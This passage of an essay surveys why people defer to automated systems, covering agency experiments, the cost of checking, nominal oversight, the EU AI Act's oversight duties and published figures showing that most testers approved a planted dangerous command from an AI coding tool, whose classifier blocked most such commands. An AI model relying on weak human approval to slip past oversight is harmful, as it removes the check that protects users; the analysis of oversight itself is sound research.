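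Greater acceptance alone would be a poor sign that the remedy worked, since people could just be deferring more. Pagliari and colleagues warn that explanations should not merely look convincing and lead operators to accept suggestions without question. A display of the machine's intentions works if people reject more of its wrong decisions with the display than without it.

### Restoring the feeling without the power

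An objection to this remedy is that designers can restore the feeling of control without giving people any actual control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, found that even a brief flash could have this effect. Participants pressed a key to brake a circle moving across a screen, trying to stop it near a target. They knew the system would sometimes stop the circle whatever they did, and it did so in 90 of the 105 trials in each block. In half of those 90, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key.

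The 24 participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they had stopped the circle themselves. When the key did nothing to stop the circle, the flash still made them feel slightly more in control, with average ratings of 6.08 with the flash and 5.82 without it. A second experiment with 24 new participants found a slightly larger difference, 5.51 against 5.07. Flashes at random moments lowered the ratings, so the flash did not raise them merely by attracting attention.

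People whose ratings fell most under automation also gained most from the flash, with a correlation of 0.43. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that responses like the flash might therefore help people who feel least involved. However, they calculated both the fall and the gain by subtracting the rating without the flash, and random error in that rating would produce some positive correlation even if the flash helped everyone equally.

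Nakashima and Kumada's earlier experiment, reported in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (2020), suggests another drawback. In a similar braking task, 27 people saw a circle stop either suddenly or gradually, with or without a target. Adding a target or making the stop gradual made participants feel more in control when the system braked, but less in control when they braked themselves. With both features, their ratings no longer differed by a statistically significant amount between the two kinds of trial. The researchers think a gradual stop made it harder for participants to tell whether they or the system had braked. A driver who cannot tell may also fail to notice that the software has stopped braking.

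Supporters of restoring the sense of agency acknowledge these dangers. Nakashima and Kumada say that an illusory sense of agency could make people careless and cause accidents, and that designers who create one may be deceiving users. They reply that a person with no sense of agency may disengage, and so be unable to take over when the system needs help. Pagliari and colleagues likewise think the ethical problems must be weighed against the benefit of keeping operators engaged.

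This reply is more convincing if the person can still intervene. A driver in a self-steering car can still brake, and a feeling of involvement that kept their eyes on the road could help them do so. In the flash experiments, the key did not work as a brake on most trials, so even a fully engaged participant could not have corrected the system. Nakashima and Kumada also say that their method would not help people who merely watch a system, who are the people most likely to be out of the loop.

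The reply also assumes that a false belief can produce useful behaviour. The driver needs to recognise that they may have to step in at the next bend, but the flash made people more inclined to believe, falsely, that they had caused the last stop. That belief might keep someone watchful, or it might convince them that they already had everything under control. Nakashima and Kumada measured only ratings of agency, so their experiments cannot show which would happen.

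## The view that people defer because checking seems not to pay

People may also defer to machines because checking takes time and effort and rarely finds a mistake. On this view, how much in control they feel matters little. A doctor who feels fully in charge of a diagnosis and one who feels like a bystander will both skip the check if they think the computer is almost always right, or if ten more patients are waiting.

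### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

Suppose an uncaught error takes 1,000 minutes to fix, and a two-minute check catches 80% of errors. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, each check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 minutes on average, four times the length of the check. A user who believes the machine is wrong only once in 1,000 cases expects the same check to save 0.8 minutes and skips it. Over 100 cases, that user avoids 200 minutes of checking but can expect to lose 800 minutes to errors that checks would have caught.

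With these figures, checking is no longer worthwhile when errors are rarer than one in 400. But users can have other reasons to skip a check, even if they know the true error rate is one in 100.

| Situation | Value of the check to the user (minutes) | Cost to the user (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 8 | 2 |
| The user believes errors are one in 1,000 | 0.8 | 2 |
| The check catches only 10% of errors | 1 | 2 |
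| Checking delays other work, at a cost of 10 minutes | 8 | 10 |
| The user bears only a tenth of the loss | 0.8 | 2 |

In the last case, skipping the check makes sense for the user, but whoever bears the other 900 minutes of the loss would want the user to check.

Engineers have modelled supervision in a similar way. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which people are more likely to consult information if it is valuable and easy to get. Some theorists conclude that people are adapting sensibly when they check a reliable machine less.

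### Trust and workload

Users seldom know a machine's error rate, so they have to judge how far to trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, trust rests on beliefs about what the machine does, how it works and what its designers meant it for. Trust makes people more inclined to rely on the machine, but workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect whether they do. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

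Lee and See call trust well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. Trust that is right on average can still mislead if it does not change with the situation. Suppose one case in 50 is unusual, and the machine is wrong once in 20 unusual cases but only once in 1,000 ordinary ones. Averaged over all cases, a check is worth about 1.6 minutes, so a user who knows only the overall error rate never checks, even on unusual cases, where a check is worth 40 minutes.

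Workload matters because monitoring competes with other tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias largely by how people allocate attention. People monitor a machine more closely if it is less reliable, as this view predicts. Parasuraman and Manzey also warn that two operators who share the monitoring may each make less effort, so a second checker may add less protection than a manager expects.

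*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of human performance that reproduced complacency, along with the effects of task complexity, of varying the machine's reliability and of periodically returning control to the operator. A simulation has no feelings of control, so such feelings are not necessary to produce this pattern, though they could still contribute to it in people.

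People's general inclination to trust machines is a poor predictor of whether they will miss machine errors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the machine's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the machine's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs further research.

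### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A reliable machine gives its users little evidence about how often it fails. Suppose it errs once in 100 cases, and a new user checks every case and catches 80% of the errors. This user has a 45% chance of finding no errors in the first 100 cases. To rule out an error rate of one in 400 with 95% confidence, they would have to check about 1,500 cases in a row without finding an error. Most people would probably stop checking long before that, and would then no longer find the errors that could correct their belief about how often the machine fails.

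Users who rarely see an error also get little practice at recognising one. If their chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 20%, a check that saved 8 minutes on average now saves only 2, which is as long as the check takes. The errors may also become harder to recognise, because designers tend to fix common faults first, leaving failures in unusual situations that neither they nor the users foresaw.

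Gegoff and colleagues tested how the reliability of an automated adviser affected the decisions of 193 students and members of the public. On each of 120 simulated missions, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles according to travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the adviser recommended one. Its advice was correct on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Participants with the more reliable adviser were faster and more accurate overall, but more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong.

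Half the participants saw a fuller display of how the adviser had calculated its scores. Unlike the other half, they did not reject more good advice from the 65% adviser than from the 90% one. But they still accepted more bad advice from the 90% adviser, perhaps because they monitored it less and so were less likely to look at the explanation.

Checking the advice may not have been worth the effort. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 18 Australian dollars, or 15 cents per mission if spread evenly, so perfectly checking an adviser that was right 90% of the time would have earned them at most 1.5 cents more per mission on average. But a lack of feedback cannot explain why they accepted bad advice, because they learned after every mission whether the adviser had been right.

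### When an aid is worse than none

People find it easier to stay wary of an unreliable aid, but such an aid can still do harm. People may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below roughly 70–75%, according to Wickens and Dixon (cited in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' 2025 paper *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people may keep depending on such an aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people do this to save mental effort for other tasks.

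This threshold is only a rough guide. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, and harm someone who would be right 85% of the time but often defers to it. A single reliability figure also doesn't show which kinds of error the aid makes. If one scan in 100 shows a tumour, a program that never reports a tumour is 99% reliable but misses every tumour. Reliability can also be hard to measure. A technical note from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that software for predicting conflicts between aircraft can appear very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the method of analysis.

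In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 36 students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. They did this without help, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. When they answered correctly, they were slower with the 50% aid than with no aid. The 82% aid did not significantly change their speed.

The researchers excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult cases right when the 82% aid was wrong, taking this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But people who over-rely on an aid would also do badly on those cases, so this may have excluded the most deferential participants.

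People can also rely too little on a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave participants its answer and an estimate of its certainty. It was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. Participants worked with it much less efficiently than pairs of people work with each other. If they only wanted to save effort, they should have deferred to it more. Overconfidence may partly explain why they didn't, since Zhang and colleagues report that people who are more confident in themselves than in a machine tend to disregard its advice.

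### Making people answer first

If people skip checks to save effort, one remedy is to make them work out their own answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means pushing people to think about a case before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. People had to give their own answer first in one, wait for the advice in another, and request it in the third. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who were more inclined to think hard.

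Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging defendants also support asking people for their own answer first. Incorrect advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement.

Users can compare their own answer with the machine's in a moment, but they first have to spend time on every case working out that answer. If this takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, users spend about 33 hours on 1,000 cases to catch an average of 0.8 errors. A hospital that bought the machine to save time might save none, and doctors who rush their first answers might catch few errors.

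Over-reliance may also be worse in ordinary use than in the laboratory. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Many real systems show their advice straight away.

Employers could instead plant errors and hold users responsible for missing them. One planted error in every 50 cases would make checking worthwhile for users who otherwise expected almost no errors. But this deliberately makes a reliable machine less reliable, which Bainbridge opposed.

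### When deferring is reasonable

If the machine really errs only once in 1,000 cases, the user in the original example is right to skip the check. A serious error will occasionally get through, but preventing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. However, improving a machine does not always make the combined result of machine and user safer, because users may become less careful.

| Machine's errors in 100 cases | Share the user catches | Errors that get through |
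|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

In this invented example, more errors get through when the machine makes 3 than when it makes 10, because the user has stopped checking. Once the machine makes only 0.5 errors, the lack of checking no longer matters.

For this reason, some researchers argue that organisations should generally not let an algorithmic tool take over a high-stakes decision unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. If no tool meets that standard for the whole decision, they would give the machine only the parts where it does and leave the person with real work to do. They would allow a clearly weaker tool as a second opinion in some cases, because people stay wary of it, but they warn that users may become complacent as the tool improves.

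In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public insurer that handles about two million injury claims a year, planned to divide the work this way. Its software could accept simple claims but could not decline any. Staff would decide the rest, such as claims involving multiple severe injuries. A mistaken acceptance might cost the insurer money, but the software could not wrongly refuse to cover an injured person.

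A machine that outperforms an expert on average may still be worth checking. Suppose an expert makes 5 errors in 100 cases and the machine makes 2, both of which the expert could spot at a glance. Deferring completely would let those two errors through needlessly. An organisation should compare the machine alone with the machine plus the checking that people will actually do, including the cost of that checking.

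### Easy checks and high stakes

The account is weakest at explaining why people skip an easy check when a lot is at stake. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes 10,000 minutes. Skipping the check saves time on average only if the machine errs less than once in 48,000 cases. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Comparing a ship's computed position with another source takes little time, and running aground is very expensive.

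One reply is that the crew thought the system was practically infallible. But one could explain any skipped check by assuming that people believed errors were rare enough, so researchers need to measure what people believe. Such measurements give the account mixed support at best. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used a machine that was 75% reliable, after being told that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% were more accurate. The account also implies that people who come to expect more errors should check more and catch more. However, Zhang and colleagues describe another study in which changes in people's estimates of a machine's reliability did not significantly predict how well they identified its failures.

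Raising the stakes seems to reduce deference somewhat. In a visual search experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people relied more on their own abilities when tasks labelled as difficult carried higher rewards. In a simulated-flight study, making people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey do not consider this conclusive. But Shaw and Nave found that payment and feedback did not eliminate the harm done by wrong AI answers. People who accept a machine's answers out of habit may never consider whether checking is worthwhile.

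A feeling of control could also affect whether a check seems worthwhile. The simple rule assumes that users notice no errors unless they check, but people may expect to notice some anyway. Suppose a doctor expects to notice 70% of the machine's errors without a deliberate check, and 80% with one. At one error in 100, the check seems worth only 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.7) × 1,000 = 1 minute, so the doctor skips it. If the doctor would really notice only 10% without checking, the check is worth 7 minutes.

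This doctor skips the check because it doesn't seem worthwhile, but it seems that way only because they overestimate their ability to catch errors. A veto can give someone a false feeling of control in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters would need to ask people how often they think the machine is wrong and how many of its errors they expect to notice without checking.

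## The view that institutions leave people in control in name only

An organisation can make someone responsible for approving a machine's decisions without giving them the means to stop the wrong ones. A benefits officer may have to sign off every decision a computer makes, but have only two minutes for each, see only the computer's score, or need a manager's permission to change a decision. On this view, the officer has control in name only, and the computer's decisions stand because of how the organisation arranges the work, even if the officer is willing to check them.

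### Why a power to reject may achieve little

The share of a machine's errors that a reviewer corrects depends on time, information and authority:

share of cases reviewed × share of errors recognised × share of rejections that take effect

Suppose the computer decides 240 benefit claims a day and gets 12 wrong. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so the officer can review 24 claims in eight hours, a tenth of the total. If they pick these at random, recognise 80% of the errors in them, and a manager overrules half of their objections to the computer's decisions, they correct 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% of the errors, or about one every two days. The officer still signs the other 11 or 12 wrong decisions each day.

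A more careful officer would hardly help. An officer who recognised every error in the claims they reviewed would still correct only 5% of all errors, while one with time to review every claim would correct 40%.

The officer may understand this and so have no illusion of control. In that case, the illusion is held by the managers, lawmakers and members of the public who know that a person signs off every decision and assume that this person can stop the bad ones. Researchers who asked only the officer how much control they felt would not detect it.

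In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish an operator's bias from faults in the working arrangement. They argue that an error caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias, even if the operator had evidence against the machine's advice. Their example is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to list possible targets in the Gaza war. Analysts reportedly approved some targets after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths are a case of wrongful use or malicious misuse rather than automation bias.

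Debates about autonomous weapons also produced the concept of meaningful human control, the opposite of nominal control. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), it requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions and to be able to intervene effectively. If a doctor corrects a diagnostic program and the program discards the correction, the doctor lacks meaningful control, even if their judgement is good. The concept has no agreed definition, and Liu and Xu acknowledge that it is hard to apply directly in law.

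### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can benefit from keeping someone with little control nominally in charge if that person takes the blame for failures. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as by design.

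One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain out. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

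Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic safety system that would have helped, because the information in the control room was misleading. The case shows how people can have the authority to intervene without the information to do it well, and then take most of the blame. It does not show that nominal control leads people to accept a machine's decisions.

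Official rules can also shift blame towards the operator. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that when an accident arises from the way the pilot and autopilot interact, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447, such rules leave the pilot as the only part of the system that can count as having failed.

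Operators do not always take the blame. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When technicians entered certain commands quickly, a software error made the machine report that it had delivered no dose when it had. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* ran a headline blaming a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became public, and that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

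A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame, and Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. But her comparison suggests that people more readily blame an operator who seems to have had a chance to prevent the accident. Experimenters have tested a similar idea.

### What a manual mode does to blame

In experiments reported in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people prefer machines to have a manual mode, which lets a person take over. But when a machine with a manual mode fails, others blame the user more, even if the user lacked the time or ability to take control. Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments in *The Illusion of Control: How Manual Mode Shifts Blame from AI to Humans*, a commentary for the American Council on Science and Health.

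Dinerstein describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that was safer than human drivers. The car swerved into another car, and both drivers were badly hurt. Half the participants learned that the car could only drive itself, and the other half that it had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable.

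Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot surgeon that cut an artery, a program that missed a tumour on an X-ray and a trading program that lost a widow's savings. But the manual mode shifted only part of the blame. According to Dinerstein, participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human user.

In another experiment, 454 Americans answered questions about a self-driving car that injured a child. If the car had a manual mode, participants were more likely to think that its owner had caused the injury and could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with blaming the owner more. Dinerstein reports that participants blamed the owner even when they knew that the AI made fewer mistakes than people.

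In the first of these crash stories, the owner whose car had a manual mode had decided not to use that mode. Participants may have blamed the owner for that decision, and not just for having the option. A closer test of nominal control would compare two versions of the same accident involving an employee, one in which the company had installed an override that nobody could use in time and one with no override.

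Other experiments on blame fit this account but do not settle it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human more. In another online experiment, participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take over from a partially automated car, but did not shift any blame from the driver to the manufacturer.

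By contrast, in the first study of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for mistakes that led to crashes. Each story had only one driver, so perhaps people blame a machine harshly when it acts alone but shift the blame to a human when one is also involved.

None of these experiments measured whether anyone accepted a machine's mistake. Their results suggest that an organisation has a reason to keep a person nominally in charge, because that person will take some of the blame. The threat of blame might even make that person check more carefully, if they have the means to.

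Users may themselves want nominal control, so organisations need not impose it on them. Dinerstein describes how 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars, one of which cost 10% more because it had a manual mode. Most still wanted the manual mode after learning that autonomous cars drove more safely than people and arrived sooner. A manufacturer that adds a manual mode may be giving customers what they want as well as protecting itself.

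### Policies that require human oversight

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance, and found three approaches to oversight.

| What the policy emphasises | Number of documents | Example |
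|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions that a machine makes alone | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

An agency can easily avoid limits on fully automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. Policies that require meaningful human involvement try to prevent this, but Green found that none defined "meaningful" precisely. They generally called for overseers who could override the algorithm, understood how it worked and considered other relevant information.

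Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms promise protection that people usually cannot provide. He cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training and instructions to verify. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

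Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make bad algorithms seem acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it can change them. He thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all.

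Oversight policies can also shift responsibility to junior staff. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and representatives of the companies behind the system blamed the people using it. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen or supplied the system.

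Green's evidence supports two criticisms of human oversight. One is that people defer to machines too much, as the London police seem to have done. The other is that human discretion is itself unreliable. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and Green argues that they usually do so in harmful ways. Because these judges are using their authority, their decisions are not evidence that people with formal power let the machine decide.

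There is also some evidence that overseers can help. Green mentions an evaluation of a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict the risk that a child will be removed from home because of abuse or neglect. Staff who decided which families to investigate overrode many of the tool's errors.

He would make organisations responsible for showing that oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the proposed oversight was effective. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval.

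### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Green wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires more than a signature. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
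- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

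These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that came into force that July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 address all three of the benefits officer's problems to some extent. But neither sets a minimum time for each decision or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation might train its staff to recognise automation bias and give them a stop button, then assign them 240 cases a day. Whether this counted as effective oversight would depend on how regulators and courts interpreted the Act.

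### How often people approve a coding tool's requests

Some of the most detailed figures on human approval come from Claude Code, an AI tool that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it needs the user's permission to run many of these commands. Anthropic, which makes the tool, published the figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company was justifying its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic classifier that blocks commands it identifies as dangerous, so it had an interest in showing that human approval worked badly.

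Users approved 97% of the requests, but most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%.

In an experiment where the right answer was known, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

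The testers were not working on their own code or on a real project, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repeated requests wear people down, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Repetition also cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session.

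Anthropic tested the classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 89% of them. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point. A full comparison would also need to include how often the testers and the classifier blocked safe commands, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every dangerous command.

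The testers had more than nominal control in one sense, because they could see the command and stop it with a single click. The view that people skip checks that do not seem worth the effort fits their behaviour at least as well as this one does. But users do not decide how often a tool asks for permission by default, and Anthropic says its permission requests could require users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command.

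Users were much more selective about Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. They may think a plan is more worth reading than a single command because it sets the direction of a whole task. But they can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which takes no skill at spotting danger. The two rates therefore do not show that the same users would catch serious errors more often in plans than in commands.

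### When approval can work

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures come from asking people to approve too much. People might do much better if requests were rare and important and a rejection was final. Anthropic still recommends that users review the tool's high-stakes changes to systems that run live services. Liu and Xu similarly propose that AI handle low-risk routine tasks alone, that people supervise medium-risk tasks, and that people make the final decision on high-risk ones.

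The example of the benefits officer shows how much this could achieve. Suppose the agency sends the officer only the 24 riskiest claims each day, that these include 9 of the 12 errors, and that the officer's rejections are final. If the officer still recognises 80% of the errors they see, they correct about 7 a day without working longer hours or becoming more skilled. That is 60% of the total, compared with 4% before.

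Most of this gain comes from choosing the right claims to send. If the agency sent 24 random claims instead, they would contain about one error, and the officer would correct less than one error a day even with final authority. Asking the officer to review fewer claims is therefore not enough. Sorting also leaves any errors in the other 216 claims uncorrected, and these may include cases where the computer gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

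Green doubts that better design can solve the whole problem. Like Bainbridge, he points out that the people checking a machine's decisions may be worse at the task than the machine. He thinks officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it. But he regards the limits of human oversight as an open question. He suggests studying structured methods, such as asking people for their own answer before they see the algorithm's. He also suggests studying existing practices, such as requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. These requirements might prevent some bad overrides, but they could also make accepting the algorithm's answer the easiest choice.

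Some European guidance suggests that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision is really automated. But if an algorithm makes 2 errors in 100 cases and an agency expects its staff to reject 10, at least 8 of those rejections must be wrong.

Researchers could get better evidence by planting known errors in people's real work without telling them which cases contain them. They could randomly vary how many requests people receive and whether their rejections are final, while keeping the share of errors the same. They would record how many errors people caught, how many correct decisions they rejected and how many of their corrections took effect. This view would gain support if people with fewer requests and real authority caught far more errors without rejecting many more correct decisions. If those people still approved most of the errors, nominal control could not be the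 main explanation for missed errors. The researchers would also have to intercept the planted errors before they affected anyone, so that no claimant lost a benefit because an officer missed one.

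## Whether tools make people feel more control than they have

If people defer to machines because they feel in control, tools must first make them feel more control than they have. Experiments with software suggest that some tools produce this illusion much more readily than others. Psychologists thought for decades that it was easy to produce, because people in experiments seemed to show it with lottery tickets and push buttons, but later researchers had trouble repeating some of those results.

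### Langer's lottery tickets

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best known of Langer's 1975 studies, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matching one that a chooser had picked. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

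In another study, every ticket had three numbers. Some participants learned their numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to exchange each ticket for one in a different lottery with an obviously better chance of winning. Sixty-four percent of the people who had learned their numbers gradually kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Those who had learned gradually were also more confident of winning. Langer concluded that choice, involvement, competition and familiarity can all lead people to treat a game of chance as a game of skill.

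Someone may ask a high resale price for a ticket without expecting it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest that the choosers may have liked their football player more. They may also have thought about how much they would regret selling a ticket they had picked if it went on to win. Langer matched the cards so that the same players appeared in both groups, but only the choosers got the players they preferred.

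According to Clark and Wohl, Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled in early studies to repeat Langer's effects on confidence and betting with coin tosses and dice, and a study of regular gamblers was inconclusive. The team then asked experienced gamblers to say their thoughts aloud while playing a real slot machine or roulette, and classified most of the thoughts as irrational or erroneous. Gamblers clearly hold false beliefs about chance, but this doesn't show that choosing a number or pressing a button caused those beliefs.

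### Buttons, lights and the control heuristic

People use most tools repeatedly and see a result each time, whereas a lottery player acts once and waits. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, studied a situation closer to tool use. People chose between two buttons over many trials and saw after each choice whether they had scored. Their ratings of their control depended mainly on how often they scored, and had little to do with whether the choice of button made any difference.

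Alloy and Abramson (1979), in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, asked students to press or not press a button and then judge how far they controlled a green light. When the button did nothing, students who were not depressed claimed more control if the light came on 75% of the time than if it came on 25% of the time. In another experiment, the light came on half the time whatever the students did. Some students gained money when it came on, and others lost money when it stayed off. Among those who were not depressed, the ones gaining money overestimated their control more. The light was equally frequent for both, so its frequency cannot explain this difference. (Depressed students gave more accurate ratings, though later researchers have questioned how general that is.)

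Thompson, Armstrong and Thomas (1998) proposed in *Illusions of Control, Underestimations, and Accuracy* that illusions of control arise because people judge their control with a mental shortcut, the control heuristic. They ask whether they intended the outcome and whether it seemed connected to what they did, for example because it came straight afterwards. If so, they conclude that they caused it, without working out how often it would have happened anyway.

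Judging control by how often the wanted outcome follows an action works well for a light switch but badly when the outcome is common. Pressing a dead button doesn't change the chance that a light comes on, so its ΔP, the difference between that chance with and without a press, is zero. But someone who keeps pressing it sees three times as many apparent successes when the light comes on 75% of the time as when it comes on 25% of the time.

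The heuristic can also make people underestimate their control. Someone who turns up a thermostat and waits an hour for the room to warm may doubt that the dial did anything. So a tool should produce the strongest illusion of control when people usually get what they want soon after using it, for reasons that have little to do with what they did. Even then, many people may not have the illusion. In Msetfi and colleagues' version of the button experiment, the median rating of control for a useless button was close to zero.

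### Choosing is not enough

Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm that choosing produces an illusion of control. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In each, some people chose between options that were equally good as far as anyone could tell, and others received one at random.

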